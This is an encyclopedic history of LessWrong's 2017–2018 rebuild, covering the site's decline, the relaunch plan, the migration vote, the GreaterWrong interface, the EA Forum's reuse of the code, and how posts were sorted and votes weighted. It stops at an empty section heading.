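# The 2018 relaunch of LessWrong and its early design and moderation philosophy

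## Why LessWrong was rebuilt and what its team wanted

LessWrong is a public discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, where anyone with an account can publish essays and readers comment and vote. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and added his Overcoming Bias essays to it, according to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement. Those essays, which readers call the Sequences, deal with belief, evidence, language and changing one's mind, and the community treats them as its founding texts.

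Old LessWrong, which ran from 2009 to March 2018, used a modified copy of Reddit's code. Readers could vote a post or comment up or down. The resulting score was called karma, and each user also had a running karma total from other people's votes.

### How the old site emptied

LessWrong's best-known writers left over several years. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned most of his attention to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, who had posted on LessWrong as Yvain, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Other contributors went to work for two nonprofits close to the site: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky does AI research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Many of the rest moved to Facebook, Tumblr or personal blogs. The *History of Less Wrong* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety researchers, suggests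 that writers were drawn to their own blogs partly because they could develop a voice there without asking whether a subject fell within LessWrong's scope.

By late 2015 Matthew Graves, a moderator who posts as Vaniver, was asking whether to close LessWrong. In *LessWrong 2.0*, Graves quoted a user who had found that only seven people had earned more than 100 karma in the previous thirty days. Fifty-eight points was enough to rank in the top fifteen. Graves also quoted Alexander, who had written on Tumblr that the remaining users were like restless ghosts in an abandoned building, and that "it's pretty much diaspora all the way down".

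Graves compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which drops away once it has done its work, because the site had already brought MIRI the funding and publicity it needed. But Graves also thought that by 2012 writers had said most of what they had to say about rationality. After that, nobody was sure what counted as on topic, so people wrote less, fewer readers came, and people wrote less again. Graves had already found a developer, and MIRI and Trike Apps, which maintained the site, were willing to make and fund changes. Several prominent former members liked the idea of everyone returning at once. Even so, Graves leaned towards shutting off new posts and keeping the old ones as an archive.

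One hostile user made things worse by creating fake accounts (hundreds a day, by one later recollection) to vote down people he disliked. A former moderator complained that he could ban such an account but could not undo its votes, and that a replacement took about ten seconds to make. Trike Apps worked for free, so nobody could demand better tools.

### Salamon's case for a single conversation

In November 2016 Anna Salamon of CFAR posted an argument for returning to LessWrong. Salamon thought that the world needed "something like a miracle of good thought" to have decent odds of survival, and that the rationalist community, the loose network of people who had gathered around the Sequences, had a real chance of helping. As evidence, Salamon cited the community's record on AI risk, a subject that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had helped make respectable.

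To be useful, these people would have to think together, so that one person's results became another's starting point. Salamon called this having a single conversation, in which people reply to one another, share a vocabulary, and build on arguments that the group already accepts as probably valid. When someone points out an apparent error, the author takes it into account or answers it. All of this is much easier when everyone can assume that the others have read the same posts. LessWrong had once supplied those posts, but by 2016, Salamon wrote, five rationalists in a room could no longer assume that they had all read the same things.

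Posting to a shared site also posed a collective action problem, because the writer bore the burden alone while everyone in the conversation benefited from its greater coherence. Salamon therefore asked people to treat posting and commenting on LessWrong as a form of civic virtue.

One commenter replied that the scattered network worked well enough, since *Crony Beliefs*, an essay then circulating, had reached nearly everybody without a central site. Salamon granted that good ideas mostly spread, but said people had no way to know that an idea had spread, or to write a rebuttal with some confidence that others would press the original author to respond. Another commenter gave the example of a friend who had asked how to bring a book to the community's attention, and admitted that it helped to know an insider.

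A harsher critic doubted that rationalists were wise enough to justify talking to each other instead of reading everyone else, and suspected in-group bias. Someone replied that economists mostly cite other economists, and economics has survived. That is true, but economics has many results to justify its insularity. Salamon's main evidence came from a single subject, AI risk, and Salamon conceded that the community's contribution to solving the problem, as opposed to publicising it, was more controversial.

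### The team and its mandate

The discussion under Salamon's post also included a more practical complaint that nobody could tell who owned LessWrong or who was working on it. One commenter proposed making Graves "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that open-source programmers give to a project's final authority. The idea gained support, and Graves got the role.

Oliver Habryka had recently quit the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports that movement, and was wondering what to do next. By his account, he asked Graves on a New Year's Eve walk whether he could revive LessWrong, and Graves, who had no plans for it, said yes. Habryka became the main programmer, though he says he was not yet a very good one. Ben Pace ran the project with him, Raymond Arnold (Raemon on the site) did part-time web development, and Graves helped part-time from MIRI.

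The project had modest funding, with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who had also helped design the software. For comparison, a programmer commenting on Salamon's post had estimated that rewriting the site from scratch would cost about $100,000, or a year's work for one person. Legally, the project belonged to CFAR, which helped with the accounting and allowed donors to claim tax relief.

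Habryka published the team's plan on 15 September 2017, and the open beta of the rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, opened within a week. The plan has 296 comments in the archive on GreaterWrong, an independently built interface to the site.

The plan opened with a diagnosis of LessWrong's decline, in which Habryka asked why the site should have succeeded rather than why it had declined. He argued that any online platform decays unless somebody has the authority, money and motivation to keep repairing it, and for years nobody at LessWrong had all three. Most of the site's faults were fixable, but everyone had assumed that someone else would fix them. Habryka included himself, having put off working on the site for months in the vague hope that Arbital, a startup building a platform for explanation and debate, would solve the same problems, which it did not. With a new codebase and a clear line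 of authority, he wrote, he could build in an afternoon a feature that had previously required a hired contractor and weeks of getting permission.

That dealt with what Habryka called the zeroth bottleneck. He then named three more. The biggest, he thought, was that the community had no way to build up common knowledge. The second was that readers could not easily tell the good posts from the rest, which he planned to address by promoting selected posts to the frontpage and giving trusted users' votes more weight. The third was that moderators lacked a workable system for doing their job.

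### A canon that writers could add to

Habryka gave the example of Facebook, where he could read an excellent discussion and forget it within a week. Even if he remembered it, linking to it was a nuisance, and it had no title he could mention to a friend. The community could not build on its best ideas of the previous five years because it did not know what they were. A reader of the plan noticed that even Yudkowsky had referred in passing to "that thing I wrote on FB somewhere", where an old LessWrong post would have had a link.

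Habryka contrasted this with physics, where new ideas go into journals and those that prove to be new, important and true eventually go into textbooks. The next generation of students learns from the textbooks, and some of those students write the next papers. The rationalists had no equivalent of journals or textbook publishers. They had a textbook of sorts in the Sequences, but it was about ten years old, the existing texts rarely changed, and nobody who wrote a good essay could expect it to enter the next edition.

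So he wanted LessWrong 2.0 to have a canon that anyone could change. A good enough post would enter it, and a strong enough argument against something already in it would replace or amend the original. "I want writing to the new LessWrong to feel timeless", he wrote. Some early features supported this goal. Users could assemble posts into sequences, and the site tracked each reader's progress through a sequence and gave a small badge to those who finished one. The team had also compiled Alexander's best essays, hoping the collection would become a second textbook.

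The analogy leaves out how physics uses referees and experiments to decide which ideas are true before they reach a textbook. For this step, the 2017 plan relied on votes, moderators' judgement and the hope that readers would argue. The team knew something was missing. In a 2019 statement of goals, team member Ruby (Ruben Bloom) wrote that they were still debating whether LessWrong could run its own peer review process, and that some of them feared the site was drifting towards essays that give a pleasant feeling of insight but contribute little.

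Ruby also explained that the team wanted this progress to give a community the training and tools to work on "the biggest problems facing humanity", particularly the intellectual ones. Team members especially hoped for progress on AI safety. Users were welcome to come for other reasons, including entertainment.

### Alexander's doubts

Shortly before the plan appeared, Alexander had posted on Reddit a list of reasons for the site's decline, along with some scepticism about attempts to revive it. He listed trolls and fake accounts, which better software could plausibly fix, and problems with the writing, which were harder to solve. Old LessWrong had accumulated a lot of weird and embarrassing material, and Yudkowsky's subjects tended to attract cranks who could not handle them as he did.

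Habryka answered with another comparison to universities, saying that undergraduates usually give naive answers when asked how to do research in physics or how to improve society. He had once heard a plan to end political corruption with a web app. A community that takes in newcomers and encourages them to have opinions should expect many such ideas, and newcomers learn when someone explains what is wrong with theirs. Leading commenters he interviewed said they had needed three to six months on the site before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight before they posted often. Habryka thought this reasonable compared with the four years or more that academia requires. He expected newcomers to write bad first essays and wanted the site to stop forcing everyone to read them.

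Habryka answered the claim that Yudkowsky was irreplaceable by naming half a dozen people who could write sensibly on the same subjects, among them Salamon, the researcher Carl Shulman and Alexander himself. This is a decent answer, but it gives less reason to expect a revival, since several of the people on the list were already writing elsewhere.

### Objections from readers of the plan

Several commenters raised that point. One of them argued that LessWrong lacked new writing and that nothing in the plan directly addressed the shortage. Academia can survive being miserable because it offers salaries and PhDs, but people write for internet forums because they enjoy it, and they stop when they don't. A forum also needs readers to attract writers and writers to attract readers. One great writer can sometimes break this cycle, as both Yudkowsky and Alexander had done, but a software team cannot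 produce a great writer.

This seems to me-too-small a worry only if the physics analogy is taken loosely.

Taken strictly, the analogy makes the problem worse, because a physicist who publishes in a good journal gets a career out of it, whereas people who wrote for LessWrong could get only karma and attention.

A commenter on Salamon's post had warned that cross-posting could also hurt small blogs. Search engines would favour the LessWrong copy of an essay and treat the blog's version as a duplicate, and readers who expected to find everything on LessWrong would stop visiting the blog. Some people suggested paying writers through Patreon links. Others doubted the effect would last, and one cited a study that paid almost 2,000 people to go to the gym and found that their attendance fell back to roughly its old level once the payments ended.

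Commenters disagreed about whether the new design would help. One feared that sending each new post to its author's own page first would discourage newcomers, who needed an audience most. Another said this blog-like page had moved her from wishing the project well to wanting to take part.

The team's most immediate source of material was existing writing. Pace said they had talked with Yudkowsky about importing his Facebook and Tumblr essays, and one reader promised $20 if at least fifteen of them appeared. Alexander's essays were already arriving. GreaterWrong lists seven under September 2017, including some first published on his blog years earlier. These imports helped the canon, but they didn't give anyone a new reason to write.

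Another critic asked whether the team had interviewed anyone outside the community. The critic argued that if LessWrong was supposed to help with the world's largest problems, it ought to suit psychologists, senior political advisers, national security staff and synthetic biologists, some of whom might find the existing culture off-putting. Habryka replied that people misjudge which kinds of weirdness are harmful. He argued that most popular forums are very strange, that online communities more often fail because they are boring, and that much of LessWrong's oddness came from people experimenting with better ways to hold a discussion.

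The critic replied, fairly, that weirdness had been the lesser point. The larger concern was that a site that consults only its current members may end up selecting for a social community of friends with similar hobbies and in-jokes, rather than an intellectual community of people who want to reason better. Habryka's defence of strange discussion norms does not address this concern.

### What Habryka thought in 2023

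Looking back in 2023, Habryka emphasized trust more than any particular feature. Authors had told him in interviews that they did not want to contribute because they expected the site to decline again. Their reluctance made the decline more likely, which gave maintainers less reason to stay. At the start, he had tried to break this loop by promising core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy and running for five years. He came to think that much of the redesign's value came from the visible effort, which showed people that somebody was looking after the site, much as a clean house does, though he was unsure how he felt about that in retrospect.

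This answers the incentive objection better than anything in the 2017 plan because it explains why a writer might come back without being paid. But it is the founder's own recollection, and it doesn't separate the effect of the promise from that of the new software or the returning authors.

By then Habryka had mixed views of the site's worth. He still thought it the best place to discuss whether humanity might go extinct and what to do about it. He recalled the AI researcher Paul Christiano saying that when he wanted something to happen, he wrote a blog post arguing for it, and surprisingly often someone then did it. But Habryka said that as a way of training people to think, "on a cosmic scale, it sucks". The site had no exercises and no active community of people practising together.

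## The March 2018 move and the GreaterWrong interface

For its first six months LessWrong 2.0 ran at lesserwrong.com, while old LessWrong stayed open at lesswrong.com. The team had promised in September 2017 that established users could vote on whether the new site should take over the original address. On 11 March 2018 Graves announced in *Leaving beta* that the new site was ready and opened the vote.

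### The vote

Anyone who had at least 1,000 karma on the old site in September 2017 could vote, using a link that the team sent by email or private message. Voters could choose to migrate, which would put LessWrong 2.0 at lesswrong.com, or to archive. If more than half chose to archive, the move would not happen. Unless another team stepped in, the address would probably hold a static copy of old LessWrong, which would keep the Sequences readable and need almost no upkeep. This had been the main plan before Graves got involved.

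The ballot did not include an option to keep the old site running. Graves worried that newcomers were following links to the Sequences, looking at the recent discussion, finding it disappointing and leaving. Trike Apps also had trouble patching security problems in the ageing code and no longer wanted to be responsible for it.

Some people wanted a third option. One voter ticked neither box, wrote "migrate later" in the comment field, and asked why the form didn't offer it. The team didn't answer directly, but its replies suggest the reason. It had decided to keep the site in beta until the site had all the core features of the old one, then to leave beta as soon as possible and keep improving it at lesswrong.com. By that standard, it was time to migrate. A team member added that if many voters made their yes conditional on the same fix, it would make sense to complete that fix first.

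Of the 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive. That is 87% in favour, on a turnout of about 31%.

The large margin is limited evidence of support among eligible users, only 27% of whom voted for the move. Many of the others had presumably stopped visiting years before, so their silence is weak evidence of support or opposition. The vote lasted only a week, and one user who returned seven days and a few hours after the announcement found it closed. The karma threshold also favoured veterans of the old site over people who had joined during the beta.

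More importantly, voters were comparing the new site with an archive. One found LessWrong 2.0 disappointing but voted for it because the conversation had already moved there. Another pointed out that archiving the site would prevent authors from editing their old posts. At least one user preferred a read-only LessWrong, and said that others who felt the same had already left. The vote shows that most participating veterans preferred the new site to having no discussion at lesswrong.com, but not that they approved of its design.

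### The switch

The move took place on the evening of 22 March 2018, Pacific time. At six o'clock, Trike Apps was to take a snapshot of the old database and give it to the team, who would import whatever people had written since the previous import. At seven, the site's domain name would start directing visitors to the new server, and the import would continue in the background while people used the site. At 7:40, Habryka posted that the domain had moved and that the import would take a few more hours.

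Graves had promised that old links would keep working, and one user called this the most important feature of any redesign. The team redirected old addresses to the matching new pages and watched the traffic data for failures. Links to individual comments needed more work. Shortly before the switch, a reader tried one saved in a private notebook and got a "page not found" error. Habryka then fixed the problem.

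On old LessWrong, comments survived when an author deleted a post, and anyone with a link could still read them. LessWrong 2.0 showed comments only on the page of their post, so comments on deleted posts were no longer visible. One of the deleted posts was the source of "Roko's basilisk", a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky had taken the post down in 2010, and its author, a user called Roko, later deleted the rest of his writing from the site. The surviving comments recorded how readers responded to the idea at the time. One person argued for leaving such comments inaccessible, since an author who deletes everything may want no traces left, but then conceded that the team had promised voters working links. GreaterWrong's developer made the comments readable on GreaterWrong.

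The team was also late in importing karma from the old site. It had said it would import everyone's scores before the move, and Habryka later apologised for the delay. Until the import, a veteran who had skipped the beta could have a weaker vote than a newcomer who had taken part. The import kept the old formula, which gave ten karma for each vote on a post in Main (the old site's section for more polished essays) and one for each vote on anything else.

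The move logged everyone out, so people who had forgotten their passwords needed a working recovery email. The new site didn't recognise email addresses that some users had added to the old site after the first import. One of these users, who also couldn't open the login form in their version of Firefox, worried about being locked out of both sites with no way to report the problem. The team fixed both bugs. Google and GitHub logins stayed broken until a later clean-up made lesswrong.com the site's primary address. After that, they created a new account instead of opening the user's old one.

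### Comments, phones and meetups

The comment editor drew the angriest complaints. It let people format text visually, as in a word processor, but it also recognised Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks and underscores for emphasis. The editor replaced these symbols with formatting when users typed them, but it also did this to underscores in web addresses, which broke the links. One user called the editor "unacceptably broken", though they otherwise thought the site "awesome".

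Others were happier, including one author who had pasted in a long essay from Google Docs and found that it needed no corrections, which is rare for online editors. Habryka preferred visual editing himself, but on 12 March he asked users whether to remove the automatic conversion. Users could already choose a plain Markdown editor in their profile settings, but one of the main complainants had never noticed the option.

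Users had more trouble on phones. One had given up on many comments because the editor didn't work on Android, and the team fixed that during the vote. An iPhone owner struggled to log in and read notifications, but still recommended going ahead. Around the time of the move, the comment box on some iPhones turned into a pulsing oval one letter wide. The team nicknamed the bug Bloopsquatch and couldn't reproduce it at first.

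On the afternoon of the switch, Arnold asked for more reports in *Bug Hunt* and listed the oldest browsers the team would try to support, such as Firefox 45 and Internet Explorer 11. The list covered every browser used by more than 0.4% of visitors. Logging in and commenting on the main site required JavaScript. Arnold directed people who wanted to avoid it to GreaterWrong.

Unlike the other complaints, the one about meetups concerned something the team had left out on purpose. Old LessWrong listed upcoming meetups at the side of every page. A San Francisco organiser said lesswrong.com was still the group's largest source of newcomers, and that the meetup features needed to work before the move. Other organisers had met people who discovered the site, saw an event in their city and turned up. LessWrong 2.0 had a community page for meetups, but people had to go looking for it.

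The team replied that each page should hold the reader's attention on one thing. Most websites surround an essay with links and notifications, and for each one the reader has to decide whether to keep reading, switch, or open it for later. These small decisions together use up a lot of attention. The frontpage was a partial exception, since its one purpose was to help people choose what to read, but a sidebar on every page would bring back the distractions the team was trying to remove.

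This left the organisers' problem largely unsolved. The team planned to show meetups more clearly on the frontpage, but acknowledged that this wouldn't reach someone who followed a link straight to an essay. One user suggested a notice below each post about events near the reader, and another objected that even this was too distracting. The team was also unsure what impression of LessWrong people would get from a frontpage that advertised board game nights. One supporter of the sidebar replied that the team had the wrong priorities if organisers' concerns weren't among its top three.

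Both sides had a point, but they were thinking of different readers. A page without a sidebar helps people follow a difficult argument, while people who have never heard of meetups won't know to look for them. The organisers had met people who came only because of the old listings. The team offered no comparable evidence of how much its design helped readers concentrate.

### GreaterWrong

By the time of the vote, unhappy users already had an alternative interface. On 19 February 2018 a programmer who posts as clone of saturn, or saturn on the old site, announced GreaterWrong. *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0* (saturn, 2018) described it as another way to read and write on the same site. Said Achmiz designed its visual themes and wrote much of the code that runs in the browser. The LessWrong team later banned Achmiz after long disputes over moderation. Some readers had found GreaterWrong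 before the announcement, and one was surprised to learn that it had been a secret.

GreaterWrong relies on LessWrong's API, an interface through which other programs can request data from the site. When someone opens a page on GreaterWrong, its server requests the post and its comments from LessWrong 2.0 and arranges them in its own layout. GreaterWrong also sends comments written there to LessWrong through the API, so people using either site take part in the same discussion. The API had no documentation in 2018, so anyone who wanted to use it had to read the source code and watch what the site sent to the browser.

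The two sites also shared accounts. GreaterWrong briefly held a user's password in memory, passed it to LessWrong and received a token showing that the person had logged in. Commenters on *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, the announcement on the new site, trusted this developer but feared what would happen if such mirrors became common. Clone of saturn agreed and hoped to switch to a system in which GreaterWrong would never see the password. Habryka said LessWrong might support such a system within a few months and advised caution until then.

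GreaterWrong was built to be fast, even on cheap phones and old computers. It displayed every comment in a thread, while the main site made readers click to load more. Readers could jump between new comments with the full stop and comma keys, browse old posts by date in an archive, and choose from several themes, including a deliberately plain "brutalist" one that several people came to prefer. Long posts automatically got a table of contents, which the LessWrong team had been planning to add to its own site.

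One reader on old LessWrong thought GreaterWrong was wasteful and asked why its developer didn't just improve LessWrong 2.0. saturn replied that the two sites took such different approaches to web development that many of GreaterWrong's features would be hard to add to LessWrong 2.0. Another user argued that the people best at running a service may not be the best at designing an interface, and that competition would improve both. Habryka agreed and said he had already learned quite a few things from GreaterWrong.

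During the vote, GreaterWrong became the usual recommendation for people who complained about the main site. It had a simple Markdown editor for those who hated the visual one. When users with old browsers couldn't reset their passwords on the main site, clone of saturn added password resets to GreaterWrong. GreaterWrong had no inbox at the time, so one regular user went back to the main site to check for replies.

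The user who had called the editor "unacceptably broken" wrote that GreaterWrong might solve the problem for the few people who used it, but that it had no bearing on whether the main interface was good enough to leave beta. Someone else replied that most of the users they talked to were on GreaterWrong. Habryka answered that lesserwrong.com had 30 times as much traffic.

Habryka's figure is much better evidence than one person's acquaintances, and it shows that most visitors did not use GreaterWrong. It does not show which site the most active commenters used. Most of LessWrong's traffic comes from people who read without logging in, so GreaterWrong could have had a small share of visits and a much larger share of commenters. One participant in the exchange noticed this possibility, but nobody gave separate figures for commenters. Habryka's conclusion that the main interface should decide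 the vote was still reasonable, since newcomers would see that one.

GreaterWrong was still active in the summer of 2026, when new posts were appearing on its version of the EA Forum. According to its guide, the site has nine themes, one of them modelled on old LessWrong, and also covers the EA Forum and Arbital. Bloom, in *GreaterWrong Meta*, describes it as independently maintained by clone of saturn and Achmiz.

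The underlying disagreement continued in 2025, when the LessWrong team rebuilt much of the site's code. A commenter on *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* said that GreaterWrong felt like a website, while LessWrong felt too much like an application. Habryka thought people should treat the web as a platform for applications, because a site as complex as LessWrong would be unworkable if every small interaction had to go back to the server.

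### The EA Forum adopts the code

The EA Forum soon became the second site to use LessWrong's new software. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had taken over the forum, learned that Trike Apps would stop hosting it at the end of 2018. The Centre considered maintaining the old code, customising an existing forum package, writing its own software, or adapting LessWrong 2.0.

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose the LessWrong 2.0 software for its new forum. The two communities had similar goals, and LessWrong's developers had already moved a site off a very similar system. They worked near the Centre's developers in Berkeley and agreed to provide support. The Centre accepted that depending on young software from a small team was risky. It planned to change the software as little as possible, so that each forum could benefit from improvements to the other. One reader worried that any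 subtle harm from LessWrong's karma system would now affect both communities. The new EA Forum opened in late 2018.

LessWrong and the EA Forum shared code for several years, which suggests that the code was useful beyond the site it was written for, but it became hard to maintain. Ollie Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, wrote that both sites had run exactly the same code until recently. Etherington described the forum's code as old and full of technical debt, meaning past shortcuts that make later changes slow, and said that the forum now had less than one full-time engineer. LessWrong had converted its version in 2025 with the help of some very large AI-generated changes. The EA Forum's developers decided not to do the same and began writing new code, which they expected to take another 12 to 18 months.

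### Activity before and after

Bloom's *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) has the best comparison of the old and new sites. Bloom counted how many logged-in people posted, commented, voted and viewed posts each month, and how long each had been doing so.

Activity began to recover around October 2017, while the site was still at lesserwrong.com, so the change of address in March 2018 cannot have started the recovery. The open beta had started in September, and in late October the team began publishing *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky's book about when to expect institutions to fail, which it had requested to attract readers at the start. The effect of the address change is hard to measure, partly because it logged everyone out, which artificially lowered the number of logged-in readers.

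By 2019 the number of people posting each month was about 75% of its historical level. Posts were longer, with a median of about 1,000 words compared with 500 on old LessWrong. More new people were voting and viewing each month than at any time in the old site's history, although some of them were probably old users with new accounts.

Comments did not recover. Far fewer people were commenting than in the old site's best years, and those who left at least four comments a week had declined both in number and as a share of all commenters. Bloom hypothesized that people now used Facebook for the kind of casual conversation they had once had on LessWrong, which would fit the longer posts.

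The site also wasn't growing much, with new users arriving about as fast as others left. In a rough check that Bloom trusted less than the other results, about 30% of new users came back in the first month, as on old LessWrong, but only about 5% were still returning after three months, compared with 20% on the old site. The median user visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five in the years up to 2014.

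In late 2024, LessWrong had about 40,000 logged-out visitors and 4,000 logged-in users a week, according to a reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. Around 400 people wrote a combined 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week, so roughly one in a hundred readers commented in a given week. These weekly totals can't be compared directly with Bloom's monthly ones.

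## How posts were sorted and votes were weighted

Most LessWrong readers never write anything, so the site's value to them depends largely on which posts it shows them. Old LessWrong listed new discussion posts in the order they were posted, and its editors had stopped promoting the better ones to Main. Habryka blamed both practices for the number of weak essays readers had to get through.

### From personal page to frontpage

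Under the September 2017 plan, a new post would appear only on its author's own page, which would work like a small blog, and on the frontpages of people who subscribed to that author. Subscribers could set a minimum score for the posts they saw. A post would reach the main frontpage only if someone promoted it. Authors with enough karma could promote their own posts, and moderators could promote a post if its author allowed it. Habryka also expected high-karma readers to promote other people's posts. He called this the key to the whole structure, and wanted far more people to have this power than could promote posts to Main on the old site.

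The system was much looser a few months later. According to *1/9/2018 Update* (2018), anyone could post straight to the frontpage, and moderators moved a post back to its author's page only if it broke the site's norms. Moderators were also quick to move posts from personal pages to the frontpage, and one user asked whether authors might mind. The team had considered letting authors flag posts they wanted moved, but wasn't sure the setting was worth the clutter. It expected to tighten the rules as the site grew, eventually reserving direct posting for higher-karma users who understood the guidelines.

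Moderators ended up choosing which posts to promote instead. In *About*, Pace, Habryka and colleagues (2017) told authors that moderators would promote suitable posts with the author's permission, and that authors could promote their own once they had "a bunch" of promoted posts. According to LessWrong's FAQ, which Bloom first published in June 2019, moderators routinely review every new post and mark it as spam, a personal blogpost or a frontpage post. The FAQ doesn't mention authors promoting their own work. Having a few people decide probably makes the standard more consistent, but it abandons the part of the plan that Habryka had considered most important.

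The last stage stayed closer to Habryka's plan, in which moderators and editors would feature about three posts a week that they thought most worth turning into common knowledge. The team kept that rate but called the posts curated instead of featured. Moderators pick them from the frontpage, and since September 2018 readers have been able to get them by email. By January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened each email. That is several times the number of logged-in users who visited each week at the time, so curating a post can affect how many people read it more than votes do.

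### What the frontpage was for

The team had settled its main test for content before the open beta. In the June 2017 announcement, the team asked authors whether they were mainly trying to explain something or to rally people to action. It thought posts meant to rally people were probably ill-suited to the site. The team also wanted to keep strongly discouraging highly political topics. It accepted that politics was important, but many people first came across something close to rational debate on LessWrong, and the team thought political arguments were a bad introduction to it. The team was open to a separate political area for experienced users, hidden from newcomers, where votes would count for less.

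According to LessWrong's frontpage guidelines from the open beta, the best subjects were important, neglected and hard to evaluate. The guidelines advised writers to be accurate and kind, and to say why they believed something and what would change their minds. They also advised writers to mostly avoid hot-button politics, topics the wider public was already discussing at length, and news that nobody would care about in a few weeks.

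They should also avoid talking about the rationalist community itself. The guidelines illustrate this with the physicist Richard Feynman's story about joining an honours club at school, whose members spent their meetings discussing who else was worthy to join. To make such talk less rewarding, the team planned not to count karma from posts about the community or the site toward users' totals.

None of this applied to personal pages, where people could write about almost anything. One reader noticed that the guidelines mentioned only "hot-button" issues and asked whether milder political topics were now welcome. Another thought that economics and voting systems were fine, but that a post about race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be exceptional. A member of the team agreed. The same reader pointed out that the guidelines were a post about the site, so under their own rule they couldn't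 go on the frontpage, where people would see them. The team later made an exception for important announcements.

Enforcing the rules caused friction. One moderator moved a post off the frontpage, which met with some confusion and pushback. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, the moderator said that readers needed one place where they wouldn't run into internal disputes or politics. The moderator compared the frontpage to a physics journal and contrasted it with a Facebook wall where interesting discussions gave way to "AGH ANGSTY TRIBAL CONFLICT".

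A personal blogpost is still public. Readers can find it on the author's page or in the full list of posts, or tick a box to include personal blogposts on their homepage, but most people don't change the default. One author thought a post could lose about half its karma by missing the frontpage. If an automatic tool kept a post off, the author would rather wait a day or two for a human to check the decision. According to LessWrong's page on politics, moderators keep news-driven posts off the frontpage so that few people besides longtime readers will see them.

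The frontpage ranked posts by karma and age. Habryka based the ranking on the one at Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and the FAQ describes the formula as the same. An older post stayed above a newer one only while its extra karma made up for its age. Even an excellent post therefore sank before long, which was awkward because the site's writing was meant to feel timeless. Curation was partly a way around this.

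### How much a vote counted

On LessWrong 2.0, votes from established users counted for more. Habryka argued that people who regularly produce real insights are also better at spotting them. During the 2017 beta, a vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so its weight rose by one point each time the voter's karma grew fivefold. A vote was worth 2 points from a user with 25 karma, 3 from a user with 125, and about 4.7 from a user with 2,000.

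Habryka called this a very simple heuristic and was experimenting with a more ambitious system, which the team called Eigenkarma. It borrowed from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, by way of a proposal from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Under Eigenkarma, a user's standing would depend on upvotes from other users, weighted by the standing of whoever gave them. Because each user's standing would depend on that of others, all the standings would be calculated together using linear algebra. This appealed to a site with LessWrong's history because a hundred fake accounts upvoting each other would gain little unless trusted users upvoted them too. The team was still discussing moving toward Eigenkarma in mid-2018, but vote weights continued to depend on ordinary karma totals.

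On 1 June 2018 Arnold proposed letting users cast strong votes as well as normal ones, and the change went live within the month. He thought people upvoted some comments because they were good things to say at that point in a conversation and others because they were important, which made the important ones hard to find later. Clicking the button gave a normal vote, and holding it down gave a strong vote. On the test version, normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to about 15. The team had tried logarithmic scales and disliked the results, so it picked numbers that "felt right".

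In February 2020 the team limited normal votes to 2 points. The table compares the 2017 rule with selected steps from the scale that team member jimrandomh later published.

| Voter's karma | 2017 rule | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 | 2 | 16 |

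A user with 10,000 karma adds 9 points to a post with a strong upvote, which nine newcomers' normal downvotes would cancel. The same user's normal upvote adds only 2 points, down from 5.7 under the 2017 rule. Separating normal and strong votes therefore made normal votes more equal in weight and strong votes much less equal, and the overall effect depends on how often people hold the button down to vote strongly. One high-karma commenter reported almost never doing so, and judged from the scores that other high-karma users rarely did either.

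The team openly wanted some users' votes to count for more than others'. When a fairly new user asked why anyone needed a vote worth more than 5, a team member replied that the people who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have votes worth 10 or 15 points, and that his own should be worth less because "I didn't invent a new decision theory". Another defender of weighted votes said that elsewhere on the internet, a popular thread attracts a crowd of new users whose votes swamp everyone else's.

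The beta guidelines describe voting as a tragedy of the commons, since with thousands of voters nobody has much reason to think hard about a single vote. Moderators were supposed to do that thinking, and could add bonus karma to comments they wanted to encourage.

### Did karma measure the right thing?

Weighted voting makes sense only if karma tracks good judgement, and users questioned this from the start. A commenter on the June 2017 announcement argued that karma mostly measures how much somebody writes. As an illustration, the commenter proposed

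K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

where U and D are the weighted upvotes and downvotes a user has received, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is the number of times people have read them. If a user writes twice as much at the same quality, U, D and R all double and cancel out, and karma rises by only about 23%. Under the ordinary system it would double.

One commenter replied that rewarding volume had its uses, because it made fake accounts harder to build up and bans harder to escape. Another thought that dividing by the number of reads would penalize popular essays, because later readers often don't bother to upvote a post that already has a high score, however good they think it is.

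*LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) noted that people upvote much more readily than they downvote, so anyone can "grind karma" by being active. The team was particularly worried that superficial criticism could become a reliable way to gain influence. To counter this, it considered making each downvote count double or triple against the author's karma total, without changing its effect on the comment's score.

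Most of the objections were good. A new user had nearly been too intimidated to join and thought harsher penalties would drive people away. Another commenter often voted to bring a comment to the score they thought it deserved. Suppose two newcomers write equally good comments, one with 10 points and the other with 18, and this voter takes 8 points off the second. Both comments now have 10 points, but if downvotes counted triple toward karma, the first author would have gained 10 karma and the second would have lost 6.

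Others suggested letting old karma decay. This would also have reduced the effect of the old site's extra reward for posts in Main, which veterans' imported totals still included. The published scale has no decay, but it does limit, in a cruder way, how much voting power users gain by accumulating karma. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 karma adds 3 points to a user's strong vote and nothing to their normal one.

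### Strong votes and their side effects

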